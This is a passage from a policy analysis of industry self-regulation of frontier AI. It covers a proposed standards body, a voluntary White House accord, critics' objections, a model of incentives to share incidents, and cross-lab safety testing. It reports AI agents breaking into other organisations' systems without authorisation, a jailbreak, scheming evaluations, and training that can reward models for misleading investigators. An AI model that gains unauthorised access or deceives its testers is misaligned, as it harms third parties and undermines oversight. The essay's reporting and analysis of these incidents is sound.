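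Fines of that size would hardly trouble a frontier developer. OpenAI was reportedly seeking new funding in September at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, according to Basu, and $57 million is about 0.004% of that. Expulsion is the more serious threat, because a brokerage must by law belong to FINRA to do business with the public.

In 2024 a federal appeals court limited even this power, after FINRA tried to expel a firm called Alpine Securities through an expedited procedure. The court temporarily barred FINRA from putting an expulsion into effect before the SEC could review it, because a private body probably could not lawfully hold such final power over a firm by itself. FINRA's harshest penalty therefore depends partly on government supervision. An AI body that copied FINRA's rulebook without a supervisor like the SEC would lack the most important part of the system.

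### Why the government-backed version stalled

For a few weeks in the summer of 2026, the United States seemed likely to include that part. Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal on the FINRA model (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it.

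The plan then stalled. Stan reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. In a fuller account, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李 attributes the stall to public opposition from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Nvidia's, Jensen Huang. Both explanations could be true, since officials who already had doubts could have cited the executives' objections. But both accounts derive from the same reporting by The Information, which relied on anonymous sources.

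The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved, according to 李. Congress was moving slowly ahead of the November elections, and on 14 September President Trump dismissed warnings about AI's risks as "hoaxes". The companies had wanted federal oversight, and when it did not come they went ahead with their self-regulatory plan as a second choice.

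### What SAFA would do

On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch a standards body without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). 李 lists four functions.

SAFA would support outside testing of models before deployment, but the working group had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, already tests some models. In May it signed voluntary agreements with several leading developers for access to frontier models before release, according to the accountancy firm EY. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted SAFA to add to them.

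Extra testers would help if CAISI is short of staff or computing power. But two testers can disagree, and a developer that fails one test and passes the other will publicise the pass. SAFA and CAISI would need to agree in advance whose result counts.

SAFA would write rules on how developers report safety and security incidents. At present, each company largely chooses what to disclose and when. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, writes that Anthropic recently reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta and OpenAI have also reported incidents. Without a common definition of an incident, nobody can tell whether Anthropic's four cases reflect worse controls than its rivals' or more honest reporting.

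A common rule would make the figures comparable, but it could make companies less candid, as the FMF fears broad reporting duties would. The simplest solution would be to separate the two jobs, with the FMF exchanging information about near misses in confidence and SAFA receiving reports of serious incidents. The published accounts of SAFA do not describe such a division.

Developers have made many voluntary promises about safety and security, often in general language. SAFA would turn these into standards that spell out what keeping them requires. For example, if a company has promised to test whether its models can help with biological weapons, a standard could specify which abilities it must test, how hard the testers must try to defeat the safeguards, and what result should delay a release. An auditor could then say whether the company had kept its promise. The same process could apply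 to Hassabis's list of good practice, which includes publishing technical details of models, vetting key staff and providing enough resources for safety research.

Much depends on who drafts the standards, because a vague promise could become a precise but undemanding standard, and a company that met it could claim to have passed.

SAFA would set the qualifications for independent auditors of models and of the companies that build them. This may be its most useful function. Anyone can currently call themselves an AI auditor, and companies may prefer one who asks few questions. A qualification could require technical skill, access to the relevant records and no financial interest in the result.

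The same function could create conflicts of interest. 李 names Beth Barnes, METR's founder, among the people the working group considered as scientific adviser. Amodei gives METR as an example of the outside evaluators he wants inside companies. As adviser, Barnes would have to stay out of any decision on METR's qualifications. Paul Christiano, another possible adviser, sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI.

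The companies had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a former venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI until June 2026, about becoming chief executive (金融界, *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局*, 2026). His connections might help bring the government back into the plan.

### What the plan left undecided

The September reports describe in some detail what SAFA would work on, but give much less detail about what it could do to a company that failed.

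| | FINRA | SAFA in the September 2026 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Securities Exchange Act | None reported |
| Government supervision | SEC reviews its rules and penalties | None planned |
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all firms that deal with the public | Undecided |
| Funding | Mostly members' fees | Not reported; Hassabis expected industry to pay most |
| Checks on members | Regular examinations by its own staff | Outside tests and audits; its own testing undecided |
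| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Not set out |
| Appeals | SEC, then federal courts | Not reported |

Enforcement is the most serious gap. The three companies could sign contracts that let SAFA fine them, publish an auditor's findings or delay a release. But a company that thought a judgement unfair could leave when its contract allowed and keep selling its models. The nuclear industry's peer-review body manages without legal powers of its own, but a regulator and an insurer back it. SAFA has no such backing so far.

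Membership was also unsettled. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in the first round, though their models could come under the standards later. A person who had taken part in the FMF's work was sceptical of the project and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to concerns about risk by creating another institution. SAFA could answer that criticism by publishing its first adverse finding against one of its founders.

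### From SAFA to the White House accord

Five days after The Information's report, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino explains, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control: the company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor assesses the controls, and an independent board committee receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

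Three of the four layers are inside the company. The fourth, the external audit, is of little use unless the auditor is competent and independent, which SAFA's qualifications are supposed to establish. Zuckerberg and Huang resisted a government-backed body but both signed, so they evidently did not oppose every form of outside checking.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. They agreed to meet regularly to set standards, a task that overlaps with SAFA's but involves twice as many companies. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. It was unclear how the board, the companies' meetings and SAFA would fit together.

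SAFA's founders do not appear to have announced a launch by early December, although their target extended into 2027. Amodei, who had called the accord only "a start", has returned to the idea of binding law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a managed pace for the frontier as a whole. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. If one of the three companies behind SAFA thinks testing and auditing should be required by law, it is hard to present voluntary self-regulation as more than a stopgap.

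### Ball's alternative: private judges with a public licence

If membership is voluntary, a company needs a reason to join a body that can judge it. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggests protection from lawsuits, an incentive that neither Hassabis nor the SAFA reports mention. Dean Ball, a policy researcher then at the Mercatus Center and the non-profit Fathom, proposed that the government authorise and oversee private bodies that certify developers. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that joined and met a higher standard of care would gain protection from tort claims (civil claims for harm) over their customers' misuse of their models.

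If a criminal used a certified company's model to write software that empties people's bank accounts, the victims could sue the criminal but generally not the developer. The protection covers only misuse by users, so it would presumably not have covered OpenAI in July, when its agents attacked Hugging Face without a customer telling them to. It also does not extend to civil rights or consumer protection law, although Ball would allow legislators to add other harms to the scheme if they added matching protection.

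Ball would have certifiers judge whole companies instead of individual models. He points out that developers update their models almost weekly, and that older legal thresholds missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from extra training after the main run. Hassabis's regularly updated benchmarks partly address this objection. But judging the whole company would also cover its research practices and the models it uses only internally, which brings Ball closer to Amodei's position.

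Unlike Hassabis, Ball wants several bodies to compete. He thinks a single central regulator would adapt too slowly, and that nobody yet knows which approach to AI governance is best. Competing certifiers could try different standards and ways of checking compliance, and a developer unhappy with one certifier's rules could switch to another. The danger is that developers would choose whichever certifier asked least of them. Ball includes safeguards against this, but they depend on a government agency that can recognise lax certification before an accident exposes it.

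Under the scheme, some people harmed by AI would lose the right to sue its developer. That may be justified if certification prevents more harm than the threat of lawsuits does. The scheme also has to attract developers. If they think courts are unlikely to hold them responsible for their customers' crimes anyway, they gain little from the protection and have no more reason to accept Ball's judges than SAFA's.

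## The case against leaving coordination to the companies

Under the FMF's exchange, SAFA and the White House accord, the companies decide how closely anyone monitors them. Critics of this arrangement include a founder of Microsoft, a former Meta executive, the head of a smaller AI company and several writers on competition law. Some fear that a private body will take the place of legislation. Others expect its rules to shut out smaller developers, or suspect that companies join mainly to protect their reputations.

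### A private body in place of a law

In an August interview with the New York Times, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates rejected the voluntary approach favoured by the Trump administration and the leading companies. "Self-regulation on the most dangerous tool ever invented?" he asked. "No, thanks!" He also said in the interview, which appears in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), that executives who worry in private keep quiet in public because they are trying to raise money. According to Reuters' *Bill Gates joins calls for AI safeguards, including legislation* (2026), he told NBC on 27 September that safeguards and monitoring have to be "a required thing" and called on Congress to legislate.

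Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs until early 2025, is less alarmed about the technology but equally doubtful about the arrangement. *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told a conference in Amsterdam on 24 September the companies could not go on "marking your own homework" for another 10 or 20 years. He wants baseline standards of transparency, testing and accountability that apply to everybody, though not necessarily tests before release.

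Gates and Clegg both say that self-regulation is not enough. The substitution argument is that a voluntary body also makes a law less likely, even if the companies act in good faith. After an accident, legislators must either pass a difficult law or appear to do nothing. If the industry sets up a new body, they can instead wait to see how it performs, while its members ask them not to duplicate its work. If it performs badly, that may become clear only after public attention has moved on.

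The events of 2026 only partly fit the argument. According to Stan, the three companies turned to a private body only after the plan for a federally supervised one had stalled, so SAFA did not cause that plan to fail. But the White House told the companies to settle standards among themselves first, which is close to what the critics fear. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, sees a longer pattern. It argues that the vast majority of AI safety efforts have been voluntary and industry-led, and that official interest in catastrophic risk ended up tying governments more closely to the industry.

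But pressure for legislation did not ease that autumn. On 22 September, two days before news of SAFA's design broke, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). By November, Amodei was again asking for binding law. A better test will come once SAFA is running and its founders have to decide whether to back a particular bill or ask Congress to wait.

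Substitution would matter less if a private body could do the same job as a law. Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that it cannot. He accepts that Amodei means what he says, but points out that the bank supervisors Amodei cites as a precedent work inside banks because the government requires it, under threat of heavy fines.

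Karpf also asks who would pay the outside evaluators that Amodei wants to place in each company. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He expects that an evaluator earning $80,000 for similar work at the next desk would eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. If evaluators earned as much as the staff, he thinks the money would have to come from funders with a stake in the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

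The Enron comparison supports only half of his case. US law already required Enron to have an outside audit, but that requirement did not by itself produce an honest one. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. A law on AI evaluators would likewise have to settle who chooses and pays them. In late September OpenAI and Anthropic were selecting their own evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026).

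### How a safety standard can raise rivals' costs

A safety test costs roughly the same whether the developer has a million customers or a hundred million. Suppose a standard obliges every developer to spend $50 million a year on tests, audits and paperwork, and that each company would otherwise keep 20% of its revenue as profit. These invented figures show the effect on three companies:

| Company | Annual revenue | Cost of the standard as a share of revenue | Profit before the standard | Profit after it |
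|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $20 billion | 0.25% | $4 billion | $3.95 billion |
| Medium | $2 billion | 2.5% | $400 million | $350 million |
| Small | $200 million | 25% | $40 million | Loss of $10 million |

The small company must raise its prices, find patient investors or leave the market. If two companies of its size left and all their customers moved to the large one, the large company would gain $400 million in revenue. At the same margin, that would add $80 million in profit, which is more than the $50 million the standard costs it.

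A company can profit from a rule that makes its own product more expensive if the rule hurts its competitors more. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman named this effect in a 1983 paper, *Raising Rivals' Costs*. It can happen without any intent to harm competitors, because engineers who draft a standard tend to describe what their own company already does, so complying costs that company very little. Axios noted in July that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

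Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, made the angriest version of this argument the day after Amodei's September essay. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, Gomez calls the large developers' plan "a cartel by any other name". He agrees that AI needs guardrails and says the dispute is over who writes them and whose interests they protect.

Gomez's main precedent is the credit-rating industry. In 1975, by his account, the Securities and Exchange Commission gave three rating firms official status without publishing how other firms could earn it. The three firms charged the companies whose bonds they rated, and 25 years later there were still only three. They later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. Gomez sees the same danger in a short list of approved AI evaluators.

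The example also counts against the idea that government involvement solves the problem, because by Gomez's account the regulator built the barrier. A public licence can protect established firms just as well as a private standard can, and perhaps better, because nobody may lawfully ignore it. Like Amodei at Anthropic, Gomez has a commercial interest. Cohere sells AI to banks, telecommunications networks and defence ministries, and he has been warning customers against dependence on foreign suppliers (Nolan, 2026, *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*). Having a commercial interest doesn't make either of them wrong.

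How much the entry barrier matters depends on where a standard starts to apply. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and universities whose models fall below the frontier, which would spare the small company in the table for as long as its models stayed behind. It would face the cost once it caught up, just as it became a threat to the leaders. A body could reduce that burden by charging a share of revenue instead of a flat amount. At 0.25%, the large company would still pay $50 million but the small one only $500,000, and the body could use the pooled money to run the tests. Revenue-based fees would not stop the largest members from writing tests that suit their own models.

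A coordinated slowdown could have a similar effect without any testing cost. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports critics' concern that it could consolidate the leading developers' power just as many others are trying to catch up. That would depend on its terms. The gap would shrink if only the leaders slowed down, but a limit on the capability of every developer's next model would protect whoever was already ahead.

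The leading companies may also need relief from competition law before they can agree on pace, which makes antitrust specialists more suspicious. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) dismisses the call for an exemption as "a ruse".

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) catalogued how large AI companies engage in regulatory capture, bending public rules to their own advantage. They found that the companies and their allies most often justify this by saying that regulation stifles innovation, that rules are red tape or that the national interest is at stake. These are arguments for fewer rules, so the study supports the fear of substitution more than the fear that big companies will impose costly duties on everyone.

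A badly designed standard could justify both fears at once by being too weak and costing too much. A rule that required 500 pages of documentation but no difficult test would be expensive for a small company to meet and easy for a careless large one to pass.

### A shared reputation and who gains from it

Most people cannot tell a careful AI developer from a careless one, so an accident at one company damages the standing of all. After OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had hacked another company, the calls for federal intervention covered the whole industry. Business scholars call this shared standing a reputation commons, because every company relies on it and any of them can damage it.

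Companies can protect their industry's reputation by having fewer accidents or by persuading the public that the industry is under control. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Michael Barnett and Andrew King found that an accident at one US chemical company hurt the share prices of others, and that this spillover shrank after the industry set up a self-regulatory programme. Share prices reflect what investors believe, so safer plants or better public relations could equally explain the result. Critics of AI consortia suspect that these groups improve public relations rather than safety.

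A joint badge also attracts the least safe companies. Suppose three developers deserve safety scores of 9, 6 and 3 out of 10, but the public sees only that all three belong to the same body and treats each as a 6, so the worst company gains three points and the best loses three. If the best company can prove its quality another way, it has a reason to leave. If it leaves, the average falls to 4.5, which gives the middle company a reason to leave too. Economists call this adverse selection. Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade-association programmes in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003) and concluded that such programmes need credible penalties, like expulsion, to avoid attracting the worst performers.

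The White House accord is open to this objection because all six companies signed the same unenforceable terms. Signing brought little benefit to Anthropic, which already presented itself as the careful developer, and more to SpaceXAI, which had sent only an automated reply to a report of a chemical-weapons jailbreak.

SAFA fits the theory less well. OpenAI did have a reputation to repair after July, but Google and Anthropic were not obviously the weakest performers, and some of the developers that most worry critics were not expected to join at first. Publishing each member's results would also change the incentive, giving careful companies a reason to join and careless ones a reason to stay away, so the public could learn something from a company's absence.

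### What the critics want from governments

Gates would require a review of any AI system that someone could use to design a pandemic pathogen, and he wants international agreements on monitoring and restricting such extreme risks. He does not oppose giving federal authorities a "kill switch" to halt models, but told NBC it would not be enough without other safeguards. Karpf also relays an argument from Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, that the commission could much more aggressively enforce the rules and hold AI companies liable for harm. This would not require a new law.

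Several foreign governments and some American states have gone further than Congress. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three federal proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Measure | What it adds or requires | Status in early December 2026 |
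|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | The Commerce regulator, but no binding federal safety standards | Proposed |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | The Commerce regulator, and approval before an advanced model's release | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | The Commerce regulator, government evaluators inside companies, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | Discussion draft |
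| Australian AI Standards | Security controls, risk management, independent evaluation, rapid incident reports, published safety frameworks and regular updates | Announced; legislation expected in early 2027 |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Published safety frameworks from large developers, and reports of critical safety incidents | In force |
| EU AI Act | Risk assessment, incident reporting and security for the most capable general-purpose models | In force for these models |

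The federal proposals may not become law. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January (Parekh 2026, *AI*), but President Trump opposes new AI laws and could veto a bill.

Australia acted after an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access in June to a government portal for health-insurance statistics, according to *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026). The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and on 10 November announced six obligations for frontier developers, with a new regulator to enforce them. It had not yet published a bill or set the penalties.

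California's law partly addresses the worry about entry barriers, because its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the small company in the earlier example would not face them. But the law's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would matter even less to a frontier developer than FINRA's fine did to Robinhood. The EU can fine makers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, which would be $600 million for the example's large company.

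### Slow laws and industry knowledge

Defenders of voluntary coordination reply that legislation arrives too late, and Clegg supplies some of their best evidence. He calls the EU's AI Act "a dog's dinner" because the Commission proposed it before ChatGPT existed and lawmakers later added rules for generative AI without asking whether they needed a different law. More than four years passed between the proposal in April 2021 and the first duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after Congress passed it, longer than the 6 to 12 months in Amodei's September forecast.

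This is a good reason to act before a law is ready, but a weaker reason to expect the companies to be quick, since SAFA's target runs into 2027, about when Australia expects to legislate. A law can also avoid some of the trouble Clegg describes by leaving the technical details to a regulator that updates them.

Regulators also depend on the companies for knowledge. Only the developers have trained the largest models, and they employ many of the people who know how to test them. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) accepts this and urges policymakers to encourage those who know most to set standards. But it argues that a voluntary code is only as good as its weakest participant and that nobody enforces it. It proposes that companies and civil society write the standards and that government oversee compliance. It cites FINRA and the body that sets reliability rules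 for the North American power grid as models.

Public supervision does not remove the dependence. The AI Now Institute complains that companies such as Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, set or helped to set many of the standards used by the British and American safety institutes. A regulator that wanted to check the companies' advice would need its own testers and would have to pay them salaries that compete with those Karpf describes.

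Few of these critics want rival developers to stop talking to each other. The 2024 Brookings commentary recommends encouraging companies to work together on safety "without sharing information about prices or business plans", and calls on the government to state clearly that this is lawful. A writer in Lawfare suggests that Congress could create a safe harbour, a legal protection for conduct within set limits. Hanley and Rao reject the exemption the companies want but offer a way to structure safety talks until Washington acts. After the G7 summit in June 2026, at which Amodei, Altman and Hassabis met heads of government, a second Brookings commentary argued that the G7 should accept the companies' offer to develop standards, provided that governments make them enforceable.

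## Do competitors share what matters?

Whether the warnings that AI companies give each other cover anything important depends largely on what a company gains and loses by giving one.

### The incentive in numbers

Suppose two developers each discover one flaw a quarter, and each flaw affects both companies' models. A developer that shares a finding loses c, which covers staff time, embarrassment and any help it gives a competitor. The recipient gains b, because it can fix the flaw before anyone exploits it. If both share, each is better off by b − c a quarter than if neither does.

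Suppose each company gains b = 5 a quarter when the other shares and loses c = 2 when it shares itself. If both share, each gains a net 3. But a company that stays silent while the other shares keeps the full 5, so in any single quarter it does better by staying silent. Sharing can last only because the two companies will deal with each other again.

The weight a company gives to next quarter's payoff relative to this quarter's is d. If d is 0.9, a gain of 5 next quarter is worth 4.5 today, and a company that expects both sides to keep sharing values the exchange at (b − c)/(1 − d), or 30. If its partner always notices a withheld finding and ends the exchange, withholding brings 5 once and nothing afterwards. Sharing is then the better choice as long as d is at least c/b, which is 0.4 here, so only a very impatient company would withhold.

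The calculation changes if a company can withhold a finding without its partner noticing. Suppose the partner notices with probability p each quarter. The withholder collects 5 every quarter until its partner catches it, and this is worth b/(1 − d(1 − p)) in total. Sharing lasts only if (b − c)/(1 − d) is at least that large. Rearranged, the condition gives the lowest chance of detection that will keep a company honest:

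p ≥ c(1 − d) / (d(b − c))

With b = 5, c = 2 and d = 0.9, the answer is about 7.4%, slightly more than one chance in 14. Other figures give very different answers:

| Case (b = 5 throughout) | Cost of sharing, c | Weight on next quarter, d | Lowest chance of detection that sustains sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2 | 0.9 | 7.4% |
| Cheaper disclosure | 1 | 0.9 | 2.8% |
| Embarrassing disclosure | 4 | 0.9 | 44% |
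| Company in a hurry | 2 | 0.5 | 67% |
| Very damaging disclosure | More than 4.5 | 0.9 | None is high enough |

A patient company that loses little by sharing a finding needs little monitoring. Companies in a hurry are more worrying in AI, because a developer that expects the race to be over within a year has little reason to protect an exchange that will continue after that. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that commercial pressure could push frontier developers into a race to the bottom on safety. The same pressure would make developers less patient (lower d) and increase what they lose by sharing (higher c).

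The model leaves out a good deal. The FMF has six members, so when one stops sharing, the other five must either expel it or give up an exchange they value. More importantly, a company can share the findings that do it little harm and withhold the most embarrassing ones, and its partners would still see a steady flow of contributions.

### What a broker can change

Removing the sender's name lowers c, and so do limits on use and settled legal terms like those in the FMF's agreement.

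Raising p is harder, because the broker needs some evidence that a company had a finding to share. It can count contributions, ask a silent member for an explanation and, when a flaw becomes public, check whether any member already knew. Suppose one withheld flaw in five eventually comes to light, and in a quarter of those cases records show that the company had known. The chance of detection is then 5%, which is too low to sustain sharing in the starting case. A broker with such weak detection can still sustain sharing by lowering the cost of disclosure. If it had cut that cost from 2 to 1, a 5% chance would be enough.

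Unreported findings keep p low because a company that sends nothing may have found nothing, perhaps because it did not look. Developers have an incentive not to look, since one that never searches its test records has no embarrassing incidents to disclose and cannot be accused of hiding any.

Public rules can make this worse. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that New York's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier models, gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting incidents. They recommend systems that make reports easier to file, which lowers c in the model. They also note that no standard defines an AI incident, so a company can sincerely decide that an awkward event doesn't count. And they warn that reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results, can reward it for misleading testers and investigators. Even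 a developer that looks carefully might then be misled about its own model.

### What economists add

Formal research on information sharing between rivals began with market demand. Alison Kirby's *Trade Associations as Information Exchange Mechanisms* (1988) studied competitors that each know something different about how much customers will buy. In earlier models, rivals selling identical products at a constant cost per unit kept such knowledge to themselves. Kirby showed that they would share it if the cost of making each extra unit rose steeply enough.

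Xavier Vives, in *Trade Association Disclosure Rules, Incentives to Share Information, and Welfare* (1990), compared two rules a trade association might adopt. If the association gives its pooled statistics to everyone, a small company has no reason to contribute, because it receives them either way. Contributing becomes worthwhile if only contributors receive the statistics. AI developers have not clearly adopted this stricter rule. The FMF's exchange is limited to companies that signed the agreement, but no published term ties what a member receives to what it sends.

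These models fit warnings about new capabilities better than warnings about jailbreaks. Knowing about demand helps a rival compete, but knowing about a jailbreak mainly helps it avoid harm, so companies are probably less reluctant to share jailbreaks than the models predict.

Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn, in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003), found that companies which share security information spend less on their own security. They may still end up safer, because each can reach a given level of protection at lower cost. But without some incentive to contribute, each company will try to free-ride on the others' spending, and the benefit disappears. Similarly, if Google and Anthropic each expect the other to share every serious jailbreak it finds, both can shrink their own teams of testers.

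Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose reached a more hopeful result in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005). In their model, sharing more information leads a company to spend more on security, and vice versa. They also found that sharing is worth more where competitors' products are close substitutes, contrary to the common assumption that fierce rivals have the least reason to talk. Frontier chatbots are fairly close substitutes. The two papers differ on spending because they make different assumptions about how companies compete, and neither tests its result on company data.

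### Centres for sharing cyber threats

The nearest working comparison is the Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), through which companies in one sector warn each other about cyberattacks. A 1998 presidential directive encouraged the American industries that run critical infrastructure to set up such centres, and financial companies launched FS-ISAC the following year. FS-ISAC has let members submit reports anonymously, which is one way a broker can lower c.

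The centres rarely publish how many of their members contribute, so the evidence on free riding is patchy. The clearest count comes from Automated Indicator Sharing, a related government scheme. The Department of Homeland Security uses it to exchange technical traces of attacks, such as the internet addresses attackers use, with companies and ISACs. In June 2018 the news site Nextgov reported that six organisations outside the federal government were sending information to the scheme, while well over a hundred were receiving it.

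The figure may exaggerate the problem, because a single sender can be a hub that passes on reports from many companies, but the exchange is still far from equal. Such a scheme can also depend heavily on a few contributors. In 2024 the department's inspector general found that the number of traces shared through this one had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency had stopped contributing.

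The FMF has six members, so it should find it much easier to notice who never contributes. The cyber schemes are less reassuring about what members will share. A bank loses almost nothing by passing on an attacker's internet address, because that is information about an outsider. It gives away far more when it describes how its own staff let the attacker in.

### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's models, so the exchange did not depend on either company volunteering its failures. Both published their findings on 27 August.

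OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which powered ChatGPT at the time. Both companies relaxed some of the outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI (2025) cautioned that the two sets of results could not be compared exactly, because each company knew its own models better and the tests deliberately put models in difficult situations that may not resemble normal use.

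OpenAI's tests covered four areas:

- On instruction hierarchy, meaning whether a model puts its developer's rules ahead of a user's attempts to override them, the Claude models did very well and slightly outperformed o3 in one test.
- On jailbreaks, they generally did less well than o3 and o4-mini.
- On hallucination, or inventing facts, they refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. That avoided many false statements but made the models less useful, and when they did answer they were often wrong.
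- On scheming, which covers deceptive behaviour by a model, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best. Letting a model reason at length before answering did not always help: Opus 4 did worse with reasoning switched on.

Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that Anthropic found o3 the most robust of OpenAI's models, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to cooperate with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. Neither company's tests found a model that seemed seriously misaligned.

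In the model, cross-testing raises p, because a company that hides a weakness in a product its rival can test has a good chance of being found out. Publishing the results lets everyone see whether both sides did their share. Felstead thinks direct arrangements between developers can go deeper than a body like the FMF, because they allow binding commitments and a hands-on exchange of expertise. OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run and thought more standardised tools would make future rounds even easier.

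However, the exercise required less of the companies than it might seem. Every model tested was already public, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 earlier in August, so Anthropic's criticisms concerned products that OpenAI was already replacing. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic identified generally matched its existing research priorities, which suggests that the findings mostly confirmed what it already knew, though it did value unfamiliar scenarios such as tests of whistleblowing. The companies were also in a commercial dispute. That same month, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools for allegedly breaking Anthropic's terms of service, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*.

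PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reported that Anthropic said the exercise was meant to help alignment testing mature and to establish best practices. OpenAI called it a pilot. They do not appear to have published a second round in the 15 months since, and a single exchange gives neither company a future benefit to protect.

### Joining forces against copying

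Rivals found it easier to cooperate against a common competitor. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported, citing people familiar with the effort, that the three companies had begun sharing information through the FMF to detect "adversarial distillation". Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and a company can do this with its own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. It becomes adversarial when an outsider collects a rival's outputs in breach of the terms of service and uses them to build a competing product.

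The incentives to share are almost ideal here. A customer that OpenAI catches harvesting answers to copy its model may be doing the same to Anthropic and Google, so b is high. Reporting that customer reveals no failure by OpenAI's researchers and gives Anthropic no advantage over OpenAI, so c is low. All three companies also lose sales if a copy undercuts them.

There is also a safety argument, because a copy may reproduce a model's dangerous abilities without its safeguards, and the original developer cannot monitor how people use the copy. Distillation could also, at a stretch, fall under the FMF's category of threats, which covers attempts to manipulate models. But the arrangement would be worth having for commercial reasons alone. It shows that fierce competitors can share sensitive information through the FMF, but gives little indication of whether they would use the same channel to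 admit a serious mistake.

### The July break-in and what came out afterwards

A harder test of sharing came in the summer of 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and it later called the break-in a "warning shot" (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI*). Matias and Zhang wrote in October that developers had "quickly identified similar incidents at other firms" that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed.

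The statement is broadly right, but it runs together several different things.

It fits Anthropic best, except that Anthropic found the incidents in its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI's disclosure prompted the company to review 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and by the next day had found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Neither Anthropic nor its testing partner, the security company Irregular, had known about them. The two victims that Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed either.

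Even this search was incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August the company found a fourth case, dating from January, while gathering transcripts for the independent evaluator METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

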